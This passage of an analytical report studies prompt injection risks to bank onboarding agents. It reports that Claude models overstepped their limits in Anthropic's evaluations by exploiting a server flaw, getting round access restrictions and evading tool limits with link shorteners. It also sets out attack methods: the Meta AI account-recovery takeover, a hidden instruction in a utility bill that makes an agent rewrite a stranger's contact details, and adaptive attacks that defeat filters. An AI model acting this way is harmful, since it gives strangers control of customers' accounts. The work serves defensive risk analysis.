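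In these reports, "unauthorised" describes the agent's access to the account, not the changes it makes once inside. If a customer tells a personal agent to update their phone number and it does so, the change is authorised because the customer had the authority to request it. The record is correct, although the customer has broken the bank's terms and the bank is mistaken about who entered the change. If the agent changes the number on its own initiative, or because it followed instructions in an email it read, the change is unauthorised, even though the password is just as valid.

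Some of Mills's sources described agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. The evidence is thin, because the sources are anonymous and Mills gives no count of incidents and no example of an altered record. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". An executive at one bank told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart, or to know whether a user had authorised one. A bank in that position can notice an agent doing something odd without knowing what the customer had told it to do.

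American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that speakers at a conference shared the complaint that banks designed their fraud and identity defences for people, not for software that uses a customer's own credentials. According to Mills, Morgan Stanley has started to block third-party agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Most banks already allow read-only access or are moving towards it, much as they do for budgeting apps such as Quicken. An agent with read-only access can still expose a customer's finances, but it cannot change the account.

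### Overreach without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody is trying to mislead it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts such actions by its Claude models into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields empty.

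Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, and its categories do not include changes to bank records. But the habit of working around an obstacle would matter at a bank. Suppose the invented bank's agent cannot open an account because the applicant's email address already appears in another customer's record, perhaps because the two are married and share an inbox. The agent could delete the address from the existing record and then finish the application. No one planted any text, so a search of the documents for hidden instructions would find nothing. Yet the existing customer's record would no longer contain the address to which the bank sends security alerts, and neither the customer nor the bank would have chosen to remove it.

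### Instagram's recovery tool

The closest large real-world incident happened at Meta, a social media company. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, Meta announced in March 2026 that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. The assistant could reset passwords and do other essential account maintenance, and Meta advertised it as offering "Solutions, not just suggestions."

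At the end of May, instructions for taking over other people's Instagram accounts spread through Telegram groups. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video from pro-Iranian hackers that shows the method. The attacker first used a VPN to appear to be near the target's home town, then requested a password reset, chose to chat with the AI assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address. *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report of the remaining steps, in which the attacker gave the assistant the code, received a button for resetting the password and chose a new one.

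The code checked only that the person in the chat could read mail at the new address. The attacker had supplied that address, so the check did not show who owned the account.

The hackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images. They also said they had taken short account names with a combined resale value of more than half a million dollars. 404 Media reports that the cosmetics chain Sephora was also a victim, and that people who lost their accounts could not reach a human for help.

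In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter sent to the attorney general of Nebraska on 5 June, Meta maintains that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blames a bug in "a separate code path", which failed to check that the email address in the request matched the one on the account. The system should have rejected an unfamiliar address but instead sent it a password-reset link. Whoever received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

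Meta told Nebraska that it disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the owners of affected accounts authenticate again. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list a breach that occurred on 17 April, was discovered on 31 May and affected 20,225 people. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* gives the number as "at least" 20,225, but it is better read as a maximum. SecurityWeek explains that Meta counted accounts without two-factor authentication whose passwords had been reset through the tool and which an outsider had probably entered. The real owners may have made some of those resets themselves, using the tool as intended.

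The dates are less certain. The Decoder reports that Meta switched off the vulnerable functions on the evening of 29 May, two days before the date on which the company says it discovered the flaw. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, cites Telegram messages, seen by 404 Media, claiming that the flaw had existed for several months. That is hard to reconcile with a start in mid-April.

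The hackers' and Meta's versions also differ on what changed first. In the hackers' video, the assistant links a new email address to the account, and then the password is reset. An attacker would use the same order at the invented bank. Meta describes only a reset link sent to the wrong address, so in its version the first unauthorised change was the new password.

According to the full headline of The CyberSec Guru's *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026), hackers used prompt injection to bypass two-factor authentication. They probably did not bypass it, since Meta and the hackers agree that the method failed against accounts with that protection. Willison (2026) doubted that the attack was prompt injection, writing that it "hardly even qualifies as a prompt infection" (apparently a slip for "injection"). Willison objected to the design, which let a support bot take a user through the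 whole recovery process in one go.

On the published facts, Willison is right. Instagram's support assistant is meant to take password-reset requests from users. The attackers made such a request in plain words and lied about whose account it was, which is impersonation. It would have been direct prompt injection if, for example, Meta had instructed the assistant to refuse unfamiliar addresses and the attacker's message had overridden that instruction. Neither Meta nor the reporters describe anything like that.

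Most press coverage nevertheless attributed the failure to the chatbot. This Week in Security wrote that hackers had tricked it, and Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as open to persuasion as human support staff. Schneier went further, writing that Meta had probably blocked this tactic but that many others exist. He wrote that nobody can block them as a class, because chatbots built on language models "are not trustworthy enough for this application".

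Meta has an obvious interest in clearing its AI product, and "functioned as intended" is too generous a description of a tool that helped strangers get into other people's accounts. The letter also does not explain what the separate code path was. Still, the simplicity of the attack supports Meta's version, since the attackers needed no elaborate persuasion and an ordinary web form missing the same check would have sent the same links. Schneier's warning applies fully to any system that lets the model judge who owns an account, but much less to one where fixed code compares the address with the one on file, because nothing written in the chat can change the result of that comparison.

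The recovery tool had the flaw Hardy described. It could reset the password of any Instagram account, and it did so for anyone who supplied a username, which is public. *Update customer* has the same defect, so the invented bank would be exposed even if its model never followed a planted instruction. An impostor could apply in the name of the customer with the savings account from 2015, using that customer's stolen date of birth and the impostor's own phone number. The agent would search for the name, find the old account with a different phone number, and replace that number with the impostor's.

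## How injected text becomes a saved change, and how often it works

Prompt injection can lead an onboarding agent to change a stranger's record only if four premises hold for the same application:

1. Hostile text reaches the model.
2. The model follows it.
3. The agent holds a tool that can make the change.
4. Nothing outside the model refuses the tool call.

If all four conditions hold, the bank saves the change. Anyone who thinks a particular bank is safe should therefore be able to say which condition is false there. A good filter removes hostile text before the model reads it, and good training makes the model ignore any that gets through. The bank can also withhold the tool, or put a policy check (fixed code outside the model) between the tool call and the record.

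A bank can tell from its agent's design whether the agent has a write tool and whether any code checks the calls. Whether the model will follow a planted instruction depends on the model, the wording and the task, so the bank can only find out by running attacks and counting how often they work.

### From a utility bill to a stranger's account

Suppose the attacker knows an existing customer's name and date of birth, perhaps from a data breach. The attacker applies to the invented bank under another name and uploads an electricity bill containing the hidden instruction. *Read document* passes the hidden text to the model along with the rest of the bill.

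If the model follows the instruction, it calls *search customer* to find the customer's number. It then calls *update customer* twice, once for the email address and once for the phone number. No other software checks the calls, so the core banking system saves both values. The agent then returns to the attacker's application, which the attacker doesn't need the bank to approve.

After the two changes are saved, the attacker follows the bank's normal recovery procedure, starting by reporting a forgotten password on the login page. The bank sends the reset link to the attacker's inbox and the one-time code to the attacker's phone. The attacker then chooses a new password and logs in, which completes the account takeover.

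The takeover can still fail late, for example if the model makes only one of the two updates or if the bank asks for something else during a reset, such as a card number. Either way, the bank has a false record to repair, but an attack test that counts every wrong write as a success will overstate the number of takeovers.

### A new action or a changed value

The instruction in the electricity bill switched the agent from processing one person's application to editing another person's record. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of defences against indirect prompt injection, distinguishes this kind of switch from parameter injection, in which the agent calls a tool it had good reason to call but uses a value the attacker chose.

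A parameter injection could affect the savings customer from 2015. Suppose the customer really is applying for a second account, but a dishonest broker prepared the supporting documents. The agent is about to replace the old phone number with the one on the form. Text in a document gives the broker's number as the customer's latest, so the agent saves that instead. The tool, the customer and the stage of the case are all correct, and only the phone number is wrong.

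Software that compares the agent's calls with the steps the case requires could catch the switched action, because a new customer's application doesn't require editing an existing record. It would still let the broker's phone number through. To block that, the software would need a record of the number's source.

Parameter injection is also hard for filters to catch, because the planted text doesn't have to read like an instruction. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a user asked a banking assistant to pay a December bill that contained planted text. One version of the text was written as a message from the user to the assistant, and a filter removed nearly all of it. Another version resembled the rest of the bill, with a payee, an amount and a notice that the payment destination had changed. The filter left this version unchanged, and the assistant paid the attacker.

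### Multiplying the four chances

The four premises also give a formula for the chance that one attempt produces a saved change:

P(saved change) = P(reach) × P(follow | reach) × P(tool | reach, follow) × P(no refusal | reach, follow, tool)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(follow | reach) is the chance that the model follows the text once the text has reached it. At the invented bank, the last two factors are 1 because *update customer* can edit any record and nothing checks the call. If nine in ten hidden texts survive the conversion from PDF, and the model follows 6.7% of those, the chance of a saved change is 0.9 × 0.067, or about 6%. If the bank removed the write tool, the chance would be zero, no matter how often the model followed hidden text.

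The conditions matter because the factors can depend on each other. If a bank tests its filter on one collection of attacks and its model on another, multiplying the two results can give the wrong rate, because the texts that get past the filter may be unusually good or bad at directing the model. Ma and colleagues found a case where they were worse. When they gave their attacking software extra information, including the filter's scores and the reason each attempt had failed, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The software had rewritten its texts to get past the filter, which made them less effective as instructions. A sounder method is to send the same texts through the whole system and count the changes in the database.

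### 856 attacks on simulated financial firms

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in January 2026, judges whether an attack succeeded by its consequences. The researchers built 31 simulated financial workflows, including merchant onboarding at a payment company, due diligence on corporate accounts and KYC at a crypto exchange. Each has a database that the agent can change. They gave each workflow several deliberate weaknesses, 107 in total, based on real regulatory violations. For example, in a workflow that reviews international transfers, the payment tool has a setting that overrides a sanctions match. An attack on that weakness succeeds if it gets the agent to send the money despite a match.

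The researchers used eight techniques against each weakness, for a total of 856 attacks, and tried every attack on ten models. The average success rate ranged from 50.0% against Qwen3-Max to 6.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5. It was 37.6% against GPT-4o and about 27% against GPT-5-Mini.

The researchers classified only 214 of the 856 attacks as prompt injections. Half of these put ready-made tool settings into a request, and the other half imitated system messages. The remaining attacks were jailbreaks, such as role play and hypothetical scenarios, and social pressure, such as posing as a colleague. For prompt injections alone, the highest success rate was 51.4%, against Qwen3-Max, and the lowest was 5.6%, against Claude Haiku 4.5. Both are close to the highest and lowest rates for all attacks.

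A more important limitation for onboarding is that every attack arrived in the user's request, not in a document that the agent opened during its work. The results are still relevant because applicants write to onboarding agents, but they don't measure how often a model follows instructions planted in a document such as a utility bill. A model that has learned to treat documents only as information might follow those instructions less often than ones in a user's request.

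FinVault's comparison between lines of business is less reliable than its totals. Yang and colleagues report that insurance was the easiest area to attack and suggest that this is because handling claims involves discretion. But their insurance scenarios include supply-chain credit, debt collection and trust products, while claims review is listed under credit. The comparison therefore doesn't show that one bank department is safer than another.

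The researchers suggest that the Claude models had low rates because they kept the developer's instructions more clearly apart from the user's text and tended to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous. At a bank, asking for clarification would help only if the question went to someone with authority over the record, because if the agent asked the applicant to confirm a new phone number, the attacker would be the one answering.

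### Guard models and honest applicants

A guard model is a separate model that reads the input and labels it safe or unsafe. Yang and colleagues tested three of them on the 856 attacks and on 107 legitimate requests.

| Guard model | Attacks detected | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.2% |

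Llama Guard 3 flagged a larger share of the legitimate requests than of the attacks, which is worse than flagging requests at random. Yang and colleagues consider Llama Guard 4 the most practical of the three. At the invented bank, it would wrongly flag about 600 honest applications a day and miss two attacks in five. If one application a day were an attack, staff would examine roughly a thousand flagged applications for each attack they found.

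That estimate is probably too harsh on filters. The legitimate requests in FinVault correspond to its weaknesses, so they may look more suspicious than an average application. The two Llama Guard models sort text into general categories of harm, such as non-violent crime and breaches of privacy. A request to update a phone number looks harmless, so a classifier built for those categories is unlikely to flag it. A fairer test would use a filter built to detect prompt injection.

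### A fixed attack and one that adapts

Ma and colleagues tested several such filters. They started from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which an AI assistant carries out everyday tasks while reading text that an attacker may have altered. Its banking suite pairs each of 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill or changing an address, with each of nine attacker goals, giving 144 cases. The assistant works for an account holder, so the suite doesn't test onboarding, but the attacks do arrive in documents and transaction records.

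AgentDojo's standard attack is a fixed, handwritten text, so a filter can learn to recognise its typical features without getting better at recognising hostile text in general. AutoDojo instead writes new attacks for whatever defence it faces. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main experiments, receives a ranking of earlier attempts with the number of times each succeeded. It suggests why some worked and others failed, then writes a new version. The software tries that version on the agent and adds the result to the ranking. It repeats this six times for each target and keeps the best new text. The attacking model receives no information about the agent's internal workings or which defence is in place.

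PIGuard is a filter trained to detect prompt injection. In these tests, it scored each sentence of a document and deleted the suspicious ones before the agent read the rest. The table gives attack success rates in the banking suite.

| Model behind the assistant | No filter, fixed attack | No filter, adaptive attack | PIGuard, fixed attack | PIGuard, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.9% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 56.3% |
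| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 12.5% | 13.2% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

With PIGuard in place and GPT-4o-mini running the assistant, the adaptive attack succeeded in more than half of the banking cases. Averaged over the three AgentDojo suites tested, which cover banking, messaging and travel, the success rate was 0.0% for the fixed attack and 28.0% for the adaptive one. A bank that tested PIGuard only with the fixed attack would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

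The choice of model made more difference than the filter, PIGuard. The adaptive attack succeeded in three of the 144 cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 without the filter, and in 81 against GPT-4o-mini with it. PIGuard reduced the number of successful adaptive attacks on every model, from about a sixth fewer on GPT-4o-mini to nearly all of them on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The apparent reduction on Claude Haiku 4.5 was only two cases, and Ma and colleagues, who ran each test once, warn against reading much into small differences.

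With the same filter in place, 13.2% of the adaptive banking attacks succeeded against an assistant running on a larger model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

Filters can also delete text that the agent needs. Across all three suites, PIGuard reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by between a quarter and a half, but the loss came from the messaging and travel suites. In banking, all five models completed at least as many tasks with PIGuard as without it. That result comes from only sixteen tasks, but it suggests that a bank could run this sort of filter on bills and statements with little harm to the agent's ordinary work. Even a filter that a determined attacker can get past would stop people who copy an attack from the internet.

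Ma and colleagues also tried a simpler measure, reminding the model before each document not to execute instructions in it. With GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attack still succeeded in 50.7% of banking cases, whereas PIGuard stopped it completely. Against the adaptive attack, however, the reminder did better than PIGuard on three of the five models. On GPT-4o-mini, for example, the attack's success rate was 54.2% with the reminder and 56.3% with PIGuard, and on DeepSeek-v4-Flash it was 4.2% and 9.0%. PIGuard did far better on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 1.4% compared with 17.4%. CaMeL, a system that checks where the values in each tool call came from, stopped every banking attack on all five models. It doesn't depend on recognising hostile text, so it belongs with the controls on permissions.

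### Instructions that leave the choice to the document

The attacks also worked better when the user left more of the decision to the text the agent read. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups. Some requests named the action and every value, such as changing an address to one given in full. Others named the action but left the values to a document, such as paying a particular bill. A few left the action open too, such as doing everything on an online to-do list.

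With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user's request specified everything, 31.1% when the document supplied values, and 54.2% when the document determined the action. The last figure is rough because it comes from only 24 cases built on four tasks. A plausible explanation for the increase is that when the user has asked the agent to do whatever a document requires, the attacker can write something that looks like one more requirement.

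In most onboarding work, the agent carries out a prescribed action using values from documents, such as copying an address from a bill. An instruction to correct any outdated details it comes across is much looser, because it lets the documents determine which records need correcting. A bank could make the task more precise by instructing the agent to update only the fields on the applicant's own form, but it would still be relying on the model to follow that instruction.

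### What training has achieved

Developers train models against prompt injection by exposing them to planted instructions and rewarding them for continuing with the original task. They publish the results in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their testing. Many of the attacks come from Gray Swan, a security firm that also runs public contests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large competition in indirect prompt injection. Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes.

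The models in FinVault date from 2025 or earlier, and later models are much harder to mislead. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

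Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1 in September, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, notes a further improvement against indirect prompt injection. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are newer still, so the Opus 5 figures are no longer current for a bank choosing a model now.

A low attack success rate in one setting doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that, when Opus 4.8 was used as a browser agent with extended reasoning on, 31.5% of individual attempts succeeded without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. In the general Gray Swan test, the same model's rate was only 5.5% after 15 attempts.

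VentureBeat reported an even larger difference for Opus 4.6. All 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards. An onboarding agent that calls a few tools and reads files from strangers differs from both setups, and a bank can't tell from the system card which figure is closer to its own.

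The Decoder's report concerns Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software, while a bank connects the model to its own tools and document readers. Before relying on the figure of zero, the bank should find out which protections come with the model and which belong to Anthropic's software. VentureBeat reports that the tests in OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only one type of connection and used attacks the company already knew. A good score on such a test is similar to PIGuard's 0.0% against the fixed attack.

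### Ten tries at 6.7%

An attacker who fails once can submit another application. If each try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 6.7%, the average for Claude Haiku 4.5 in FinVault, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. Ten applications are half a percent of the invented bank's daily intake, so their number alone would not attract attention. If only one try in a thousand succeeded, an attacker would need about 700 tries for the same chance, and the bank would have more opportunity to notice them.

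Tries are independent if the result of one does not affect the next one's chance of success. Comparing the formula with published results shows that tries in real attacks are not independent.

| Model and test | Average success per try | Tries | At least one success, measured | At least one success, if independent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, FinVault | 6.7% | 8 techniques | 26.2% | 43% | Yang and colleagues |
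| Qwen3-Max, FinVault | 50.0% | 8 techniques | 86.0% | 99.6% | Yang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% | The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% | VentureBeat |

The formula overestimates the attacker's chances every time, and the error for Opus 4.5 grows with the number of tries. The Opus 4.5 results in Anthropic's system card suggest that this happens because some targets are much harder than others, so repeated successes fall on the easy ones. If attacks never succeeded against half of all targets and succeeded on 13.4% of tries against the other half, the average would still be 6.7% per try, but the chance of at least one success in ten tries at a randomly chosen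 target would be only 38%.

Sending the same file again after it fails may achieve nothing. Yang and colleagues set their models to choose the most likely output at each step, which makes a model's behaviour nearly repeatable. Under that setting, 6.7% is the share of different attacks that worked, not the chance that a failed attack will work next time. An attacker would have to change the wording or the target.

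Attempts are also not independent when the attacker learns from failures, as AutoDojo does, and this favours the attacker. An attacker at the invented bank could practise on a second account of their own, where they could easily see whether a change had succeeded. The gains from this kind of learning seem limited. Against PIGuard and GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's overall success rose only from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve, and it had stopped improving in banking by the sixth.

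If bank staff find one hidden instruction, they can search other applications for similar text and block the attacker's phone number. Each application also requires the attacker to supply a name and a set of documents, and to risk exposure. The figure of 50% after ten tries is therefore better read as a warning that small success rates add up than as a forecast. The measured 33.6% for Opus 4.5 after ten tries is more reliable, and a rate that high would still be a serious problem for a bank.

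### Is Onboarder's injection risk "Low"?

Onboarder's agents write a report for a human evaluator. CSA's risk table for the system reduces the prompt injection risk rating to "Low" once the system has file whitelisting, input guardrails and escape filtering.

File whitelisting normally means that the system accepts only approved types of file. This is a sensible precaution against programs disguised as documents, but it doesn't stop an attacker from submitting an electricity bill with injected text in it, because the bill is an ordinary PDF.

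Escape filtering removes or neutralises characters that have a special meaning to software, such as the angle brackets around web code. It can help against text that imitates the markers separating the bank's instructions from the applicant's file, which Yang and colleagues' fake system messages partly relied on. But an instruction written in ordinary sentences has no special characters to filter, and the cross-site scripting attack described earlier got around a ban on angle brackets because the model put them back.

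Protection therefore depends mostly on the input guardrails, and the evidence for them is mixed. The best guard model in FinVault missed 39% of attacks, and bunq's guardrails missed an instruction in a payment reference. In AgentDojo's banking suite, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through between 1 and 81 of the 144 adaptive ones, depending on the model. The strongest evidence in favour of guardrails comes from Opus 4.8, where Anthropic's safeguards cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%. Safeguards for Opus 4.6 did much less, lowering the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

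These results do not justify a "Low" rating for input guardrails as a general category. A bank could justify that rating for a particular model and filter if it had attacked them together many times, using texts rewritten to defeat them, and few attempts had succeeded. CSA is more cautious in a separate discussion paper with the research organisation FAR.AI, where it describes conventional controls as "necessary but not sufficient" for agents.

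The rating is easier to defend if it refers to changes to existing customers' records, which Onboarder's agents can't make without a write tool. That protection comes from the design, not from the three listed controls. The remaining danger is that planted text makes a bad applicant look good in the report. To prevent this, the system depends on the guardrails, the model's training and the evaluator's attention.

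The "Low" rating was reasonable only because the agent did not have *update customer*. If a bank copied the rating and the three controls but gave its agent *update customer*, the AutoDojo figures suggest that an adaptive attacker could succeed in anywhere from under 1% to more than half of attempts, depending mainly on which model the bank had bought.

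## What an unauthorised change costs and who pays

Suppose the attacker takes over the existing customer's account at the invented bank and sends $15,000 to an account elsewhere. If the bank refunds the customer, the loss moves from the customer to the bank, so an estimate that adds thefts and refunds counts the same $15,000 twice.

The bank also has to pay to investigate the change and undo it. Staff must work out how the thief got in, which is slow because the password reset, the login and the payment all look normal. They have to restore the old email address and phone number, including in any other system that copied the new ones, and contact the customer in a way that doesn't rely on the altered record. The bank bears most of these costs even if the thief never moves any money. Some customers will also leave even after a full refund, and the bank loses the income it would have earned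 from them.

A falsified risk rating takes no money from existing customers, so nobody complains, but it gives a criminal a lightly monitored account in which to receive stolen money. Scams in which victims sent the money themselves cost about £577 million in 2025, based on adding up the categories in the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banking trade body. Under British refund rules in force since October 2024, the bank that receives such a payment normally bears half of the refund. A bank that let a scammer in could therefore have to help refund people who were never its customers, on top of any penalty from its supervisor.

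### Takeover losses in 2025

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints that the public sent to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, while UK Finance counts cases that banks have confirmed. UK Finance has no single figure for account takeover, but two of its categories cover similar crimes. One is the takeover of card accounts. The other is remote banking fraud, in which a criminal gets into an account online, by phone or through an app and transfers money out, as the attacker in the running example does.

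| 2025 figure | Cases | Losses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, account takeover | About 4,700 complaints | $359.7 million | About $76,500 |
| UK Finance, card account takeover | 82,030 cards | £37.8 million | About £460 |
| UK Finance, remote banking fraud | 37,646 | £104.4 million | About £2,770 |

The American average is probably too high for a typical takeover, since someone who lost $200 and got it back from the bank has little reason to report it to the FBI. The FBI's counts are also hard to reconcile. *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support*, a November 2025 FBI alert, reported more than 5,100 complaints and more than $262 million in losses since January. The annual report covers a longer period but lists fewer complaints and larger losses. The FBI may have reclassified some complaints between the two publications.

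All these figures cover account takeover by every method. According to the FBI's alert, thieves usually pose as the bank, by phone or on a fake website, and get the customer to give up a password or one-time code. None of the figures separates out cases in which a bank's own software changed the contact details. They give some idea of how much a thief takes once inside an account, but not of how often thieves get in through prompt injection.

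Remote banking losses in the UK fell by 27% in 2025, to their lowest level since 2014, even though the number of cases rose. UK Finance reports that banks stopped about 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take this way. Banks might stop less after a change made through prompt injection, because some defences, such as one-time codes and call-backs, depend on the phone number in the customer's record.

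No public report seems to link a financial loss to prompt injection of an onboarding agent. That is weak evidence of safety, because banks seldom publish the cause of a fraud, and a fraud committed this way would look much like any other account takeover. EFR's *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), written by experts from European banks and insurers, illustrates the risks with hypothetical cases. In one, an attacker manipulates a customer-service agent with a refund tool into sending a large sum to an outside account. EFR considers it too early to assess the likelihood or impact of such risks accurately.

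### Regulation E

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, determine who bears the loss from most payments stolen from consumers. They cover debit cards, payment apps and most other electronic transfers, but only from accounts held mainly for personal or household purposes. A small business that loses money from its account has to rely on other law.

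Under the current text of eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the cap on what a customer can owe depends on how quickly they report a lost or stolen "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account. Customers who report within two business days of learning of the loss owe at most $50. After that the cap is $500. If a customer doesn't report a stolen payment within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that lists it, they can owe the full amount of any thefts after those 60 days, if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented them.

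In *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Benton (2025) gives an example. A thief takes a debit card on Monday, and the customer notices that day but doesn't report it until Friday. The thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The customer owes $50 of the first payment and $450 of the second, or $500 in all. If the $600 payment had come first, the customer would owe only $150, because reporting on time could have prevented only the $100 payment. When a theft involves no access device, the first two caps do not apply and the customer owes nothing for payments up to the end of the 60 days.

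Carelessness doesn't raise the caps on the customer's liability. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, gives the example of a customer who writes the PIN on the card. The bank cannot raise the caps by contract either.

### A payment made after the bank's agent changed the phone number

Regulation E applies only once the thief makes a payment, because no money moves when the invented bank's agent replaces the customer's email address and phone number. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* define an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The thief's payment meets that definition unless one of three exclusions applies.

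The first exclusion is for payments by a person to whom the customer gave the access device. Here the bank sent the reset link to the thief, and the customer did not give anyone anything. In the CFPB's view, even customers who read their passwords to a fraudster posing as the bank have not "furnished" them, so this customer has an even stronger case.

The second exclusion is for fraud by the customer. A bank might suspect fraud because its records show new contact details, a successful reset and an ordinary login. But the bank has the burden of proving that the customer authorised the payment, as Benton (2025) explains in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*. A correct password and code do not prove authorisation if the bank had just directed both to a stranger.

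The third exclusion, for transfers initiated by the bank or its employee, doesn't apply because the agent changed a phone number and the thief initiated the payment. It might apply if the agent had a payment tool and followed a hidden instruction to send the money itself, but the customer still should not have to pay. An older version of the official commentary, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, frees consumers from liability for erroneous or fraudulent transfers by a bank's employee, and it would be odd to hold a bank less responsible for its software than for its staff.

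The thief's payment is unauthorised, and the customer probably owes nothing. Regulation E lets a bank charge a customer for an unauthorised payment made with an access device only if the customer had accepted that device, for instance by requesting or using it. The customer did neither with the password that the thief chose. A bank could argue that the thief only reset a login that the customer had accepted years ago. The customer would then owe up to $50 if they told the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and up to $500 if they told it later.

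The 60-day limit is more dangerous for the customer because the bank now sends statements and alerts to the thief. The customer could argue that they never received statements sent to someone else's inbox. Regulation E also requires the bank to extend the time limits in extenuating circumstances. The commentary's examples are hospitalisation and long travel, and customers whose bank redirected their statements arguably have at least as strong a case.

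The customer's notice can also count as given once the bank has reason to believe that an unauthorised transfer "has been or may be made". The bank arguably has that reason as soon as its staff find the hidden instruction and see whose record it changed. If it then waits for the customer to complain, it would have little basis for charging the customer for later thefts.

Once a customer reports a theft, the bank has 10 business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 calendar days if it provisionally returns the money, less up to $50 in some cases, and up to 90 days for certain payments, such as those initiated abroad. It must correct an error within one business day of finding it. Benton notes that the bank must look beyond the payment instructions if other information in its records could help. In this case, the history of the contact details would help most. These deadlines start only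 when a customer notifies the bank, not when the bank discovers an error itself.

### Wire transfers

The FBI's alert warns that criminals who take over an account quickly wire the money out. Courts have usually treated wire transfers as outside Regulation E and applied Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of model laws that American states have adopted. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies to Consumer Wire Fraud* (2025) explains that the outcome then depends on whether the bank had commercially reasonable security procedures and followed them in good faith.

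The invented bank could argue that it did, since it sent a code to the phone number on file and received the right answer. But Article 4A also protects a customer who can prove that the thief did not get in through the customer's staff, equipment or information. A hidden instruction in a stranger's electricity bill would be a clear case, but the customer would have difficulty finding out about it because the evidence is in the bank's files.

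A lawsuit by New York's attorney general against Citibank may change which law applies. In January 2025, a federal district court held that the exemption for wires does not rule out liability for the debit from a consumer's account, according to Orrick's *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers* (2025). Citibank appealed. Perera (2026) reported in *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* that the judges seemed responsive to the bank's arguments at the April hearing. The case was still undecided in early May, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026).

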